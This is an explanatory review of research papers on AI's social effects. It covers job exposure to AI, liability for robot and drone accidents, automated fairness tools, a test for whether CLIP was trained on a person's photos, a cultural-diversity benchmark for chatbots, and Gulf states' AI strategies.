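Most of the track's papers are about systems that people already use or could soon use, and about harms such as unfair hiring, accidents and the use of people's photos without permission. Some papers report experiments on AI models, while others draw on government documents or work through hypothetical accidents.

### Which jobs is AI research moving towards?

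The surveys of AI researchers asked people to guess when machines would be able to do various jobs. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, looked instead at what AI researchers were working on. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. Their method has three steps:

1. Describe each occupation as a mix of 59 tasks, such as reading memos or lifting people, using two surveys of workers and a database of occupations.
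2. Link each task to the mental abilities it needs, from a list of 14.
3. Link each ability to some of 328 AI benchmarks, and estimate how much research is going on around them.

The middle step is there because benchmarks rarely resemble tasks people do at work. Hardly any job involves playing Go, but a program that plays Go well needs memory and planning, which are useful in many jobs.

In an example with invented figures, an office manager spends 40% of the day reading e-mails, which requires understanding language, and 60% motivating staff, which requires understanding people. If research activity scores 0.8 for language and 0.1 for understanding people, the manager's exposure to AI is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. A clerk who spends 90% of the day reading and 10% motivating others would score 0.73. The real calculation works the same way but covers many more tasks and abilities.

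Tolan and colleagues found that AI may affect some jobs that earlier waves of automation had not. They also found that some of the abilities that attracted the most research, such as processing images and sound, matter mainly for tasks that take up relatively little labour in advanced economies. Dessart, Fernandez Macias and Gomez Gutierrez later applied the method to more than 100 occupations in a JRC report and put engineers among the most affected.

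Research activity is an odd way to measure what AI can do. Tolan and colleagues admit that breakthroughs do not always come where people put in the most effort. The measure could also understate what AI can do, because researchers may drop a benchmark once AI has mastered it. A high exposure score also does not necessarily mean job loss. An engineer with a high score might lose work to AI or use it to do more, depending partly on wages and on demand for what the engineer makes.

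The paper also predates ChatGPT. In March 2026 the JRC published an update, *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era*, which covers 127 occupations in Europe from 2008 to 2024. The most exposed abilities now include searching for information, understanding and producing language, and logical reasoning. Almost every job uses these, so the mismatch that the 2021 paper found has largely gone. Exposure rose exponentially in all occupational categories, and skilled jobs are more exposed than elementary ones. The update still measures exposure rather than job losses, so a sector with a high score could be hiring.

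A newer approach starts with how people use AI. *Working with AI* (2025) combines usage data with estimates of how often the AI succeeded at what people wanted. This reflects work more closely than counting benchmarks does, but it can only cover tasks people already try to do with AI.

### Who has to prove what went wrong?

If a robot injures somebody, the victim can sue, but usually has to prove the case. This is the burden of proof, and it matters most when the evidence is unclear, because whoever bears it then loses. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, also from the JRC, examine how hard this would be for victims of AI systems. What a victim has to prove depends on the type of claim:

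- **Fault:** somebody was careless or meant to do harm, and this caused the damage.
- **Product liability:** the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and the defect caused the damage. Nobody need have been careless.
- **Strict liability:** a risky activity led to the kind of damage that made it risky. The victim doesn't have to prove any misconduct.

In the paper's first imaginary case, a colourful baby stroller is parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. A street-cleaning robot drives into it and slightly injures the baby. The robot's vision software may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner. Perhaps a recent update had made the software ignore uncertain detections, to stop the robot from avoiding obstacles that weren't there. Alternatively, the city may have failed to install a fix, vandals may have put stickers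 on the banner to confuse the robot, or somebody may have hacked the robot.

Suppose the parents hire an expert and the manufacturer hands over all its records. The expert finds that the stroller was missing from the robot's list of detected objects. That is useful evidence, but it does not explain why the software missed the stroller, or even rule out that the stroller's brake was off and the stroller rolled into the robot. The manufacturer could then show that the same robot stops correctly in slightly different light. The expert is left with a correlation between a missed detection and a collision, and has probably cost the parents a lot of money.

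In another case, a delivery drone hits a child, and what an expert can check afterwards depends on the drone's design. If the drone keeps a list of obstacles, the expert can check whether the child was on it, but there may be no such list if a single neural network turns camera images directly into motor commands.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that the law should make it easier for victims to prove their claims, but leave open how. Their cases only partly support this, because they show that proof can be very difficult but not how often it would be. The team deliberately chose accidents that insurance would not cover, and assumed the worst case, in which the victim sues the supplier of one AI component. Parents who sued the maker of the whole robot might do better, since a court could well decide that a robot that hits parked strollers is defective, whatever went wrong inside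 it. Some of the possible causes, such as a missed update, could also affect ordinary software.

The EU has since changed part of the law. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who had to prove fault, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. If a case is still too complex for the victim to prove, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The parents in the example would benefit if they sued the manufacturer, but if they sued the city for careless supervision, they would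 still need to prove fault under national law.

JAIR also lists a viewpoint by Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, and a paper on AI and consumer law by Lippi and colleagues, *The Force Awakens*.

### Can software make itself fair?

Building a prediction model requires choosing an algorithm and many settings. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software tries many combinations and keeps the one that scores best on a measure the user picks, usually accuracy. Some newer versions also try to score well on a measure of fairness. In *Can Fairness be Automated?*, Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) ask to what extent this approach can make models fair.

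One common measure of fairness is demographic parity, which requires the model to select the same proportion of every group. Another is equalized odds, which requires the model's error rates to be the same in every group. In hiring, this means that a good worker's chance of selection doesn't depend on their group, and neither does a bad worker's.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and 50 of the As and 20 of the Bs would be good workers. Here are three ways to choose:

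| Method | Hired from A | Good workers among them | Hired from B | Good workers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire exactly the good workers | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Hire the best 35 from each group | 35 | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| Hire the best 35 from A and a random 35 from B | 35 | 35 | 35 | about 7 |

The first method makes no mistakes and satisfies equalized odds, but it fails demographic parity because it hires 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The second satisfies demographic parity but rejects 15 good workers from A and hires 15 bad ones from B. The third also satisfies demographic parity, but it chooses carelessly from group B and sets many of the people it hires up to fail. Software that checked only demographic parity could not distinguish the second method from the third.

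The measures also conflict. When one group has more good workers than another, a model can satisfy both measures only if it selects good and bad workers at the same rate, which makes it useless for hiring.

The case for equalized odds here depends on only 20 of the Bs really being good workers. In practice, that number might come from managers' past ratings. If the managers were prejudiced and 50 of the Bs were really good, a model that matched the ratings perfectly would satisfy equalized odds and repeat the prejudice. Weerts and colleagues similarly say that equalized odds tends to preserve whatever bias is in the data, while demographic parity tends to change the status quo. To choose between the two measures, you need to know where the data came from, which you can't learn from optimisation.

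AutoML also covers only part of the work. Somebody has to decide what to predict, collect the data and use the results, and any of these steps can cause harm. One of the paper's examples is a healthcare algorithm that underestimated the needs of black patients. Its developers used spending on care as a measure of illness, but less was spent on black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. Tuning the model to predict spending more accurately would not have fixed this.

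Weerts and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate fairness, but that AutoML tools are still worth having. The tools can quickly show a hospital or an employer how much accuracy they would lose by meeting each fairness measure, without requiring much technical knowledge. They can also find a new model for each problem, which helps because a model that is fair in one setting may not be fair in another. This seems right, though the paper is an overview of the field and does not test whether people who use such tools make fairer decisions. An obvious danger is that a company will treat a good score as proof that it has done enough, which is why Weerts and colleagues suggest calling the tools "fairness-aware" instead of "fair".

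### Did a model learn from your photos?

CLIP, an OpenAI model that image generators such as Stable Diffusion have used, learned to match images with text from about 400 million captioned pictures. OpenAI did not publish the pictures, so people cannot search them for their own faces. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) devised a test for whether a person's photos were used in training, which needs only access to the model, the person's name and some photos of them.

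The test checks whether the model can match a person's face to their name. The tester shows the model up to 30 photos of the person and has it choose from 1,000 names, repeating this with 21 phrasings such as "a photo of" followed by the name. If the model chooses the right name more often than any other with at least one phrasing, the tester concludes that the training data included captioned photos of that person.

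Hintersdorf and colleagues could not check their answers against OpenAI's secret data, so they used similar models whose training data they could search. Some had learned from a public set of 400 million pictures. The team trained others on a set of 2.8 million, after adding photos of 100 actors and leaving out another 100. These are the results with 30 test photos per person:

| | Small dataset | Large dataset |
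|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 100 | 144 |
| People not in the data | 100 | 8 |
| Correctly identified as present | over 95% | over 69% |
| Wrongly identified as present | under 1.8% | 0% |

The small-dataset results are for actors who appeared 75 times each. When actors had 10 photos each in the training data, the test still found about two-thirds of them, and with one photo each it found about a quarter. With one of the models, the test found about three in five of the people who appeared 25 to 50 times in the large dataset.

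The 0% error rate is weak evidence because it rests on only eight people, as famous people missing from the large dataset were hard to find. Zero errors in eight tries is compatible with a true error rate as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. The paper also reports an accuracy of more than 70% for the large dataset, but this figure means little because 144 of the 152 people were in the data, so answering "yes" every time would have been right 95% of the time. The method did very well on the small dataset, which is the better test.

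The experiments included only celebrities, to avoid violating anyone else's privacy. Private individuals usually have fewer captioned photos online, so the test would probably miss more of them. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a company did not use your photos.

A positive result is more convincing, and Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that people could use it in court to enforce their rights under European privacy law, including the right to have their data deleted. A sceptical judge might want one more check first, because the choice of names matters.

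The team built its list from common American names. If a tester adds one Turkish name to such a list, a model might pick that name for a Turkish-looking face that wasn't in its training data. The paper suggests using other names from a similar culture, and a court should probably require this.

The same test could also hurt people. If a model were trained on photos of patients with a particular disease, anyone who could show that you were in the data would learn something about your health. Removing names from captions would make the test harder, but Hintersdorf and colleagues suspect that a model could still link a face to a job, a home town or a username.

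### Counting cultures in a chatbot's answers

In *WorldView-Bench*, Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2025) tested whether eight language models drew on more than Western ideas when answering 175 questions. These were questions like whether a country should return artefacts to its former colonies, or whether religious institutions should influence the law. An OpenAI model wrote the questions, and two human experts reviewed them.

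Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then went through the answers and sorted the references in them into eight categories. Seven are cultural: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African and Indigenous. The eighth, "Others", holds everything else, including references that have nothing to do with culture. If pᵢ is the share of references in category i, the score is:

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₈ ln p₈) / ln 8

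This is normalised entropy, a standard measure of how evenly things are spread. It is 0 if all the references fall in one category, 0.33 if they are split evenly between two, and 1 if they are split evenly among all eight.

The models scored 0.13 on average, equivalent to a split of about 92% to 8% between two categories. Apart from "Others", Western references dominated, even for Fanar, a model built in Qatar for Arabic speakers. When Mushtaq and colleagues told the models to consider many traditions, the average rose to 0.26. They then gave each of several copies of GPT-4o a culture to represent and had another copy merge their answers. This system scored 0.94.

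The jump to 0.94 is less impressive than it sounds. The two lower scores are averages over eight models, while the highest is for GPT-4o alone, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4o's own earlier scores. The system was also instructed to represent the same cultures that the score counts, so a high score was to be expected. GPT-4o both wrote the answers and sorted the references, and there were no human labels to check the sorting against.

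A more basic problem is that the score counts references regardless of whether they are accurate or useful. An answer that mentions Confucius, the Quran and Ubuntu in a sentence each could score higher than a careful explanation of one tradition. A sensible answer about technology that mentions no culture would be classed as "Others" and score badly. An even split is also a strange ideal for many questions, since a question about one country's festivals should presumably get an answer about that country.

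The benchmark gives decent evidence that these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, referred to Western ideas far more than to others unless asked not to. It gives much weaker evidence that the multi-agent system understands other cultures better. Another of the track's papers, *Undesirable Biases in NLP* by Van der Wal and colleagues, discusses the general difficulty of measuring bias in language models.

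### Six national strategies in the Gulf

In *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) compared the national AI strategies of the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They sorted passages from the documents into themes and also looked at laws on privacy and cybersecurity.

The paper describes the region's approach as "soft regulation", meaning that governments publish strategies and ethical principles but pass few binding rules. All six countries had signed up to UNESCO's non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, but none had joined the Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI. All six strategies mention privacy, five mention accountability and three mention human oversight.

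Albous and colleagues see an advantage in this approach because it lets governments adapt quickly and companies experiment. They also warn of "ethicswashing", in which a government announces principles that nobody enforces. They acknowledge that their data cannot show how common this is, since a strategy does not show what officials do with it. They are inconsistent about Bahrain, crediting it with a comprehensive strategy in one place and faulting it for not having one in another.

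The comparison is most useful where it checks a strategy against the law. Kuwait's strategy, for example, promises to protect privacy, but the country's 2024 privacy regulation covers only telecommunications and IT providers and exempts the government's use of data.
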